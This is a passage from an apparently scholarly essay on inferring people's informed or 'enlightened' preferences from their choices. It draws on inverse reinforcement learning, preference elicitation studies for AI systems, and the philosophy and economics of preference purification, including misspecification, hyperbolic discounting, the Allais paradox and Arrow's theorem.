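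Another 120 people learned that the diner knew all about the restaurants, and saw her choose the café on earlier trips. They thought it most plausible that she had given in to temptation or, when she took the detour, that she was avoiding temptation. A further 71 people got none of this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the machine's top three explanations were the same as theirs.

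The machine's inferences from simple behaviour roughly match people's. But the diners were invented, so nobody could check whether the machine's or the people's inferences were correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. Setting k to zero also requires the normative assumption that the diner's original plan is what she really wants and the donut is a lapse. Bernheim wouldn't rank saving above spending if a man misunderstood neither, so he presumably wouldn't rank the diner's plan above the donut if she misunderstood neither.

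### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between a machine's model of how people choose and how they really choose. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe how it can lead to strange conclusions. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a model that assumes she knew may infer that she likes walking. Someone who keeps forgetting his password may appear to enjoy resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action requires some theory. If a machine learns from a video in which a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, its model must specify whether the punch reveals anything about his values.

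The main example is procrastination. Suppose a student has nine days to write a paper. Finishing it is worth 3.6 to her, doing the work is worth −1, and the reward comes two days after the work. With k = 1, doing it today is worth −1 + 3.6/3 = 0.20, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 3.6/4 = 0.40. The comparison comes out the same every morning, so she puts the work off until the last day, when she can't delay any longer and does it. If finishing early is slightly better, a rational student would write the paper on the first day or not at all.

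Steinhardt and Evans simulated a student like this and tried to infer how much she cared about the task. After six days, a model that assumed she was rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated the whole episode as noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

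Testing how well a model predicts behaviour won't necessarily expose such an error. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days. A model that includes her real goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it might get two days wrong, so a designer who compared their predictions would choose the first.

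Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how much misspecification these methods can tolerate in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Some errors do little harm. If a shopper buys the brand 73% of the time and the analyst thinks σ is $2 when it is $1, he will infer that she values the brand at $2 more than the generic, when the true difference is $1. He will still rank the brand first.

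Other errors can lead to the wrong answer even when they are tiny. If σ is $1, a shopper buys the brand 50.5% of the time when it is worth 2 cents more to her than the generic, and 49.5% of the time when it is worth 2 cents less. A choice rule that is wrong by one percentage point can therefore reverse her inferred preference. In this case the mistake hardly matters, because it would cost her only 2 cents a box.

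A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. With the true discount factor β, adding β Σ p(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s) to someone's reward function doesn't change her behaviour, whatever h is. An analyst who believes that the discount factor is β′ will think the same about adding β′ Σ p(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s). But given the true β, this has the same effect as adding

(β′ − β) Σ p(s'|s,a) h(s')

to her rewards, and h can be as large as you like. So even if β is 0.95 and β′ is 0.96, reward functions that the analyst considers interchangeable can rank her options in completely different ways. He can rule some of them out if he has reason to think that her rewards aren't enormous, but her behaviour won't do it for him.

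### Learning from people who are known to be imperfect

If a slightly wrong choice rule can do so much damage, it might be safer to assume less about how people choose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use no choice rule at all. Instead, they assume that several people share the same goal, and that the analyst knows an upper limit on how much each one loses through her mistakes. If L(π, R) is the average reward that someone loses by following policy π when the true reward function is R, the machine keeps every R for which

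L(πₖ, R) ≤ εₖ for every person k

where εₖ is the limit for that person.

Observing a shopper who chooses worse can still narrow the range of possible preferences. Suppose a shopper buys the generic 90% of the time and the brand 10% of the time, and loses at most 9 cents a box on average from buying the worse one. If the brand were better by x cents, she would lose 0.9x, so it can be at most 10 cents better. If the generic were better by x cents, she would lose 0.1x, so it can be at most 90 cents better. A second shopper with the same tastes chooses worse, buying the brand 60% of the time and losing at most 30 cents a box. If the generic were better by x cents, she would lose 0.6x, so her purchases lower the limit on how much better it can be from 90 cents to 50.

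Each additional person can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set narrows towards the right one if some mixture of the people's behaviour is close to the best and the limits on their losses are tight. It can also do so when nobody behaves well, as long as each seriously wrong reward function would make at least one person's losses exceed her limit. They construct cases where two standard methods remain wrong by a fixed amount while theirs gets as close to the right answer as you like. But a reward function that values everything equally fits any behaviour, so the analyst always needs some other reason to reject it.

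Unlike a method that copies the average person, this one could recover a preference more enlightened than anybody's behaviour. But the losses it limits have to be measured by the enlightened standard. Shopper A pays $3 extra for a brand that would be worth nothing extra to her if she were informed, so she loses $3 a box. An analyst who sets her limit at $1 rules out her informed preference before looking at any of her purchases. To set the limit correctly, he must already have a good idea of what she would want if she knew the truth. A robotics laboratory may have this kind of knowledge about its operators because it can score their work, but it is much harder to get for shoppers.

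Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the softmax rule and prove what happens when an expert is slightly mistaken. Their method chooses the conditions for each demonstration, such as the weight of an object or the slipperiness of a road, to learn as much as possible about the expert's goal. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

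The main results assume that the expert's choices fit the softmax rule with a known amount of noise. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues let her act on a reward function close to the true one, provided it is the same in all conditions. Ignoring constant factors, they prove that

machine's loss ≤ error that shrinks as 1/n + expert's own loss

where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. If the expert's goal is right and the analyst has only misjudged how consistent she is, the bound on the last term grows with the square of his misjudgement. An error of 20% allows four times as much loss as an error of 10%.

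This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results, partly because it excludes the errors that worry them most. The expert's mistake has to be small, and the machine has to know how the environment works. Even then, the method recovers the preference the expert acts on, mistakes included, and Villin and colleagues write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias." If shopper A's false belief is small enough, a machine that learns from her will buy the brand too, and will eventually serve her about as well as she serves herself.

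Analysts often have to guess how consistent people are. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the guess is wrong. They simulated four experts in small grid worlds, ranging from one who acted at random to one who acted optimally. They ran their method on each expert, assuming each of the four levels of consistency in turn, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They compared how much probability the expert and the method gave to the best action.

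Bajgar and colleagues found that, with few demonstrations, the machine did best when it assumed the expert was less consistent than she really was. With more demonstrations, it became more important to estimate her consistency accurately. Overall, it was better to underestimate someone's rationality slightly than to overestimate it.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the brand is worth $1 more or $1 less to a shopper than the generic, and σ is really $1. After she buys the brand once, he should be 73% sure that she prefers it. If he overestimates her consistency and takes σ to be 25 cents, he will be 98% sure, which is a serious mistake if the purchase was a slip. If he takes σ to be $10, he will be only 52% sure and will wait for more evidence.

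This caution protects against random slips but not against a repeated error like shopper A's. The experiment varied only how noisy the experts were, so it can't show how well the method would work if they had false beliefs.

### Questions that direct people's attention

A machine that can't tell a preference from a mistake can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and sometimes passes close to a laptop. Perhaps she doesn't mind where the cup goes, or perhaps she does mind but was busy with the cup. In their model, the probability that she demonstrates a movement τ is proportional to

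exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ is a feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects her behaviour. If either is zero, the distance doesn't influence her movements, so her demonstrations look the same whether she doesn't care about it or doesn't pay attention to it.

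A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, and the robot then looks for remaining features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it calculates the rewards, it gives more weight to the new demonstrations for the distance to the laptop and to the old ones for everything else.

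Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: after the robot named the feature it was unsure about, after it showed what it had learned so far, and with no guidance. On a normalised scale, the reward of the movements the robot then selected rose by 0.021 when it had named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it had shown what it had learned and by 0.018 when it had given no guidance. The differences are small but statistically clear.

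The question helped the robot recover an actual preference more accurately. The researchers could check this because they had told everyone in advance that the robot should keep the mug upright, low, and away from people and the laptop. They also made sure that the robot always named the feature it had learned least about. If people had been teaching the robot their own preferences, the researchers would have had no known right answer to compare with. A person who had never thought about the laptop might start keeping the mug away from it only because the robot had brought it up.

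### Conversations that help people think

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, want people to think of new considerations. In their system, a person judges a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains each judgement. A language model then guesses which features she is using and suggests others that she might consider. If the discussion changes her mind, she goes back over the examples. The system next asks about the example it finds hardest to classify. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

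In one study, 21 people decided whether an agent that picked apples in a shared orchard was behaving respectfully. In another study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone.

| How often the method matched people's judgements | Orchard | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
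| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. People disagreed a lot about respect, which explains why a network trained on everyone's judgements did no better than guessing. The language models needed only four examples from each person in the orchard study and six in the car study. But a small network with 30 examples did better on the car dilemmas, so the dialogue's main advantage may be that it requires fewer judgements. The system used GPT-3.5, and today's far stronger models might do better.

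The dialogue also changed some people's views. Seven of the 21 people in the orchard study revised their judgements in the first stage. In interviews, several said they had begun with a simple rule, such as staying in one's own part of the orchard, and had added to it after seeing awkward examples or the system's suggestions. One person in the car study realised they needed new factors to decide cases where the initial factors were equal.

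These people may have come closer to an enlightened preference, since they had considered more of what mattered to them. They learned few new facts, though, so any improvement was mainly in their reasoning. The accuracy figures don't show whether their preferences improved, because everyone judged the test cases after the dialogue. The system may have been more accurate because it understood what people already thought, or because the dialogue had changed their judgements and it had a record of those changes.

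A study could separate these explanations by having people judge some cases before the dialogue, some straight after it, and some a week later. If the dialogue improved predictions of even the earlier judgements, it would have uncovered preferences people already had. Researchers could also randomly give similar people different suggestions. If their judgements then moved apart, the suggestions would be steering them, and it would be hard to call the result what each person would want on reflection.

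### Answers that change between sessions

People also change their answers when nobody has tried to make them reflect. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited, and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over about two weeks.

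On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. This inconsistency limits how accurately any method can predict people's answers. If someone gives her usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time, a machine that always predicts that answer will be right 80% of the time, and no machine can do better without information about what makes her depart from it.

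The softmax rule treats all of this variation as noise. Suppose one person chooses patient A in the first two sessions and patient B in the last two, while another switches back and forth at random. Each chooses A half the time, so a model that ignores the order of their answers will estimate that both are indifferent. The order can help distinguish them, because random noise should produce contradictions as often within a session as between sessions, while a lasting change of mind produces them only between sessions.

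Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models for those sessions agreed, which suggests that some people's way of deciding actually changed. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, predictions were wrong more often than for stable people, and the errors increased over time.

A later answer isn't necessarily better. Some participants used fewer of the eight features as the study went on. They may have worked out which features mattered, or they may have been getting bored. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction, but conclude that it's impossible to distinguish the two from choices alone. An AI trained on the latest answers would learn participants' actual preferences at the end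 of the study, which might be less enlightened than those it would have learned from the first session.

### Asking again after people have seen the results

We have more reason to trust a changed answer if the person has since learned something relevant. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, but people usually give these ratings before they have acted on the advice or checked it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating straight after a conversation with a chatbot and again after a related event. The second request comes when the user receives an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about travel.

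Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. The participants rated each answer on several five-point scales.

| | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

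Every average became less favorable to the chatbot, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With eight people and several scales, this is weak evidence that opinions of AI advice generally fall with time. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, and a matching email doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice.

The interviews reveal more about why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed help from YouTube, and ended up with less food than expected. A participant who spent more time with some research papers raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

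Of these methods, delayed reassessment seems most likely to bring people closer to an enlightened preference, because they can learn how the advice turned out before rating it again. But they see only the results of what they did. Someone who books a hotel that a chatbot recommended finds out whether she likes it, but not whether she would have preferred the one next door. Her second rating may also be lower because she is tired or has forgotten what was useful about the answer.

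Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as the correct one. To judge which is more enlightened, a researcher needs to know what the person learned between the two ratings and whether it was true. The participant who had relied on the old policy checked the correction against another source, and anyone else could check it too. When someone's trust falls after two days and she can't say why, the second rating shows only that she changed her mind.

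## Is there a single enlightened preference to find?

Someone who changes her mind after learning more may change it again after learning still more. Researchers who look for her enlightened preference usually assume that with enough information and careful enough reasoning, she would settle on one ranking of her options. Several philosophers and economists doubt this. If they are right, an observer with unlimited data and a perfect model of her mistakes might still find several enlightened preferences, or none.

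### Knowing what every life is like

Harsanyi and Railton both ask what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. If she is choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, the relevant facts include what each life would be like for her. In the mid-1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could know all such facts at once. As Shemmer summarises their argument, the person would have to experience each event as she would if she had led each of the lives open to her. To compare these experiences, she would have to occupy all these points of view together, but some exclude others.

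Suppose Ruth grew up in a closed religious community and wonders whether to stay. Its members' experience of life there depends partly on knowing little of any other. If Ruth only hears descriptions of the lives she could lead, she may miss things that only experience teaches. If she lives them one after another, she will return to the community remembering the world outside, so she won't experience it as someone who never left would. Sobel also considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Ruth could then experience each life properly, but she would judge them from yet another standpoint, and that judgement might conflict with the ones she made while living them.

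We can compare some lives without living them. We know, for example, that a year in prison for a crime we didn't commit is worse than a year in a job we like. So the argument doesn't show that people have no informed preferences. It counts against definitions that require complete knowledge of every possible life, because an observer can't infer what Ruth would want in a state she couldn't be in. It may not apply to definitions that require less information.

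Sobel himself has defended consulting informed desires. The philosopher David Enoch had asked why anyone should improve a person's desires if her desires are what make things good for her. We charge a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right, and we would have no reason to improve it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, but her indifference is hardly a response to how it tastes. We can see why tasting it would help without knowing whether she'll like it.

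### The order in which someone learns

Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and they might vary the order of the samples so that the toothpaste she used that morning doesn't spoil whichever comes first. These precautions don't favour any flavour.

Experience can change what people care about as well as what they believe, so the order in which someone experiences different lives can affect which preferences she ends up with. She can't erase the effects of one life before experiencing the next. If information changed only beliefs, its order needn't matter. A perfect reasoner who reads a drug's label and then a clinical trial ends up with the same beliefs as one who reads them the other way round.

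Suppose Maria is choosing between a village and a city, and we can measure how much she would enjoy a year in each. At first, she would get 5 points of enjoyment from the village and 6 from the city. Wherever she lives first, she makes friends and gets used to the place, which permanently raises her enjoyment of it by 3 points. She spends a year in each and then chooses.

| Where she lives first | Village | City | What she prefers after trying both |
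|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 8 | 6 | village |
| City | 5 | 9 | city |

Whichever place Maria tries first, she ends up having tried both and made no mistake. If the city had started at 9 points instead of 6, she would have preferred the city in either order. The order matters only because the two places started less than 3 points apart.

One response is to treat the village and the city as incomparable. On this view, x is better than y for Maria only if she would prefer x after every reasonable order of learning. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar rule for frames. If the two places were equally good instead, a small improvement to the village would make it better than the city. But if the village became half a point more enjoyable, Maria would still prefer the village after one order and the city after the other, so neither would be better for her.

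An observer who takes this view looks for a range of informed rankings and reports what they have in common. He still has to decide which orders are reasonable. For example, he might exclude one that starts with a year of propaganda about city life.

### Whose preference is it?

Another of Rosati's objections would apply even if a fully informed self were possible and had only one set of preferences. Someone might learn what her informed self wants for her and not care, because she doesn't regard that person as herself. Learning so much could also change her character, perhaps giving her traits she now finds repugnant. According to Shemmer, Rosati wasn't sure how much force this objection has. She allowed that an informed self could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addressed the concerns that made someone want a better view.

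This objection doesn't reduce the number of answers. Even if an observer correctly inferred what Ruth would want after a thousand years of study, she could reasonably ask what that has to do with her.

Railton's advisor is partly a response to this difficulty. Shemmer describes a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well, so Railton would instead ask what the informed self wants the labourer to want.

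The advisor might also settle Maria's case. Her enjoyment will be 8 points if she moves to the village and stays, and 9 if she moves to the city and stays. An advisor who set aside his own attachments and considered only hers would recommend the city, whichever place he had lived in first. But he would need a scale for comparing an attached villager's enjoyment with an attached city-dweller's, and a reason to think that enjoyment is what matters.

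Shemmer argues that Railton doesn't give the advisor such a standard. Advisors may want things for reasons of their own, just as John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path for John's benefit. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what Railton set out to define. The same problem arises if we tell an advisor who loves expensive wine not to recommend it to someone who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price, because this relies on a prior idea of what is good for that person.

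Shemmer prefers a reading on which the advisor may want for a person only what she could reasonably accept, at least in principle. In his example, the person's informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The informed self wants her to convert too, but she would have no good reason to do so, so that wish doesn't count. Shemmer thinks this reading gives a definite answer, but one that doesn't match our ordinary idea of what is good for people. The reading also seems to give the person's present outlook a good deal of influence over what she may learn from her informed self.

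### Cake, fruit and the inner rational agent

Ruth and Maria face choices that could transform them, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that a person may have no enlightened preference even when choosing lunch. They criticize "preference purification", in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They think this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants.

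In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", would judge what is best for Joe by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe, and ask whether the position of the cake would affect his choice.

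SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. This knowledge settles his choice only if there is a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be one. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he may still feel inclined to take whatever is at the front, as Joe does. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by doing so.

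Insisting that a truly rational person must rank every pair of options wouldn't help an economist discover what Joe prefers. SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and Joe hasn't invented one.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several companies sell identical electricity, it is reasonable to assume that a customer who pays more than necessary would rather pay less. The painkiller shopper who falsely believes that the brand contains a stronger drug is also making a mistake. But if she knows the drugs are the same, likes both boxes, and takes whichever is at eye level, her choices may contain no error for an analyst to remove.

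The same difficulty arises with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles:

| | Option | Prize and probability |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing |
| | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

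Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4. Under expected utility theory, which many economists treat as the standard of rational choice, nobody's preferences could produce this pattern. Let u be the utility of each prize and set the utility of nothing at zero. Choosing Gamble 1 implies that

u($500,000) > 0.1 u($2.5m) + 0.89 u($500,000)

and therefore that 0.11 u($500,000) > 0.1 u($2.5m). Choosing Gamble 4 implies the reverse.

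The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, chose Gambles 1 and 4 himself. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, noticed that both choices depended only on the same 11 tickets, and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have made him just as consistent, and that nothing shows his way of reasoning was the only correct one. Some economists instead attribute the pattern to distorted probabilities and correct for the distortion, even though the chooser has just heard the true probabilities and presumably believes them.

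The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, considers the Allais paradox a misleading example because some theories of rational choice allow Savage's original preferences. His objection is fair, but it means an economist must choose a theory of rationality before deciding whether Savage made a mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept modelling inconsistent preferences as consistent for practical purposes. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The doctor may need to fit a consistent model to those answers. The model may be useful, but the doctor hasn't discovered a consistent preference that the patient had all along. Infante and colleagues compare the doctor to an economist who needs to assign one home to every job-seeker, although some have two and others none.

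### Hausman's reply

Hausman agrees that people have no inner rational agents, but denies that purification needs them. His example is someone who cares about health and appearance, sometimes binges on sugar, and deeply regrets it afterwards. We can conclude that this person would choose fruit over cake if free of rational flaws, because we know what matters most to them. We needn't suppose that an inner agent has already weighed everything up.

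Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe always says that health, appearance and small pleasures all matter to him. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. An economist could ask Joe which situation shows his true self, but his answer may also depend on where he is when she asks.

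They also explain that "inner rational agent" refers only to an assumed capacity to form consistent preferences through reasoning without error, not to a little person inside the head. They object that economists have neither described this reasoning nor given evidence that it would produce a consistent ranking.

Hausman's method works when a person's concerns, beliefs and regrets all support the same choice. If Joe regrets choosing cake everywhere except at the counter, an observer has good evidence that his enlightened preference is for fruit. But if his regrets change with his surroundings as much as his choices do, the observer can't use them to tell which choice was wrong. Research would have to establish how common each pattern is, and the answer may differ between cake and cigarettes.

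### Consistency without an inner agent

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defines purified preferences in a way that doesn't depend on how people reason. A person is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. For example, if she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires her to choose fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her, she must also intend to choose fruit. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes met all such requirements while staying as close as possible to her actual ones.

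Nobody has to find an inner agent to apply this definition. A friend could point out the mismatch between her intentions, and she could repair it without any special power of reasoning. But more than one repair may be equally small. Suppose a shopper prefers the brand to a capsule, the capsule to the generic, and the generic to the brand. Reversing any one of these three preferences gives a consistent ranking:

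| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| brand over capsule | capsule, generic, brand |
| capsule over generic | generic, brand, capsule |
| generic over brand | brand, capsule, generic |

If all three changes are equally small, she has three purified rankings, and each puts a different product first. *The Econ within or the Econ above* treats such ties as a serious challenge. Other facts about her, such as a strong wish to save money, could break the tie, but they won't always.

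The preferences of this more consistent person are also hypothetical, so the article needs a reason why they should matter to the actual one. Its answer draws on Hausman's view that preferences are evidence of what is good for someone, and that satisfying them isn't what makes her life go well. If fruit would be good for a more consistent version of Joe, it is probably good for Joe too, whether or not he wants it. Purified preferences are therefore useful as evidence even if nobody has them. But this evidence may be mistaken, and someone who thinks, as Harsanyi did, that only a person's own wants can determine her good will probably not accept the answer.

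Consistency doesn't correct false beliefs either. To find the enlightened preference of a shopper who thinks the brand is stronger, we have to correct her belief first and then see what else needs to change.

Another possibility is that Joe's concerns are too vague to settle the matter. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) criticises attempts to infer precise preferences from people whose attitudes are often fuzzy. A related LSE blog post argues that there may be several permissible ways to trade off the things that matter to someone. Inconsistent choices then needn't involve a mistake, and an economist should presume each is acceptable unless there is specific evidence against it, such as a false belief.

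Suppose, for example, that Joe could reasonably give health anywhere from 40% to 60% of the weight in his decision, and enjoyment the rest.

| | Enjoyment | Health | Value at 40% health | Value at 60% health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Fruit | 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Doughnut | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Cake is better than fruit at one end of the range of weights and worse at the other. But cake beats the doughnut at every weight in the range, so an observer can say that Joe shouldn't take the doughnut when there is cake. A range can therefore still be useful, and an analyst who reported one exact weight would be claiming a precision that Joe's preferences don't have.

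### An impossibility result

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, set out the assumptions behind attempts to infer a person's true preferences from inconsistent choices. Their word for a frame is "context". Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, state four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
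| Normative individualism | If she chooses x over y in every context, x is better for her. It can be better only if she chooses it over y in at least one context |
| Choice context-independence | She makes the same choices in every context |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for her is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, whatever she chooses is better for her in that context |

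The first two axioms imply the others. If someone makes the same choices in every context and chooses x over y in one, she chooses x over y in all of them. By normative individualism, x is better for her than y, so one ranking describes both her choices and her welfare.

Joe violates the second axiom, which makes the last two contradict each other. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is at the front, and fruit is better when fruit is at the front. Normative context-independence implies that one of them is better wherever it is placed. An economist who wants a single ranking therefore has to give up consumer sovereignty and say that Joe is sometimes wrong. But normative individualism doesn't determine in which contexts he is wrong, because he chooses each option in at least one context.

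This contradiction is a matter of logic. The more ambitious conclusion, that no general method can recover true preferences from inconsistent behaviour, is one that Lecouteux and Mitrouchev offer only as something that "might be impossible". In support, they compare the contexts to voters. Suppose a shopper ranks three remedies differently in three situations:

| Context | First | Second | Third |
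|---|---|---|---|
| After an advertisement | brand | generic | herbal tea |
| After reading the ingredients | generic | herbal tea | brand |
| On a quiet evening at home | herbal tea | brand | generic |

She prefers the brand to the generic in two contexts out of three, the generic to the tea in two, and the tea to the brand in two. A majority vote among her contexts therefore goes round in a circle. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this sort. With at least three options, no rule can do all of the following:

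- produce a complete and consistent ranking from any combination of voters' rankings
- put x above y whenever every voter does
- rank x and y using only how the voters rank those two
- avoid giving one voter the final say on everything

Applied to one person, the last condition means that an analyst cannot let a single context decide everything. That is reasonable if the contexts are equally good. But an enlightened preference is what someone would want in a favoured context, so anyone who looks for one already treats some contexts as better than others. If the advertisement misled the shopper, few people would object to giving priority to the choice she makes after reading the ingredients. Arrow's theorem is a bigger problem in cases like Joe's, where the contexts differ only in what catches his eye.

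An analyst can also leave some options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or study only people whose choices don't conflict much across contexts. Or he can stop looking for a ranking, as the economist Robert Sugden does. Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, and would respect what Joe chooses in each context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev worry that an analyst then couldn't call a choice a mistake even if it came from addiction or manipulative marketing.

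*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) proposes that a choice should be taken to show what is better for someone only if she knows about the irrelevant features that influenced it. Suppose a voter favours a politician called Smith without realising that Smith's team has inflated Smith's visibility on social media. The voter's choice may not reflect what he wants, and the remedy is to tell him about the influence rather than to guess how he would have voted without it. Awareness isn't always enough, since an addict may know what is influencing him and wish it weren't. But if Joe knows that the display affects him and doesn't mind, he could take cake today and fruit tomorrow without making a mistake on either day.

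### Informed rather than ideal preferences

These arguments are strongest against a demanding ideal. Fumagalli avoids much of the difficulty by defending theories of welfare based on informed preferences, which needn't be perfectly informed or perfectly consistent. Ruth could form an informed preference after meeting people who had left her community and people who had returned, without knowing what every possible life is like. An analyst can credit Joe with informed preferences even if he doesn't rank every food in the cafeteria, and without assuming there is a faultless reasoner inside him.

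Requiring only that a preference be informed also makes it easier to infer from choices. Researchers can tell a shopper what is in two boxes of painkillers and watch which she buys, but they can't give her unlimited cognitive abilities. However, many different conditions can count as informed. The shopper may change her mind each time she learns more, and each of her preferences could be informed enough for some purpose. Researchers who report an informed preference should therefore specify what information the shopper had and how she received it. There may be a single answer under those conditions, but if the conditions are left open, researchers should expect a range.

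### Preferences that people construct as they choose

All these views allow that people have at least some preferences before anyone asks. On another view, people often construct a preference while they are choosing, from whatever considerations come to mind. Sunstein and Thaler suggest something like this when they say that the customers in their cafeteria example lack "well-formed preferences" before the director arranges the food. Infante and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with the aim of making people better off by their own judgement.

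An experiment with coffee mugs illustrates the idea. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. One figure may be right and the other distorted, or the students may not have valued the mug until they were asked, and the two questions led them to form different values.

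People asked to choose between two options may pick one, yet put a higher price on the other when asked what each is worth. This happens systematically with some pairs, and neither question is obviously biased. An analyst who believes people have a hidden ranking will try to work out which question distorts it, while one who thinks people construct their answers will study how each question shapes the answer they give.

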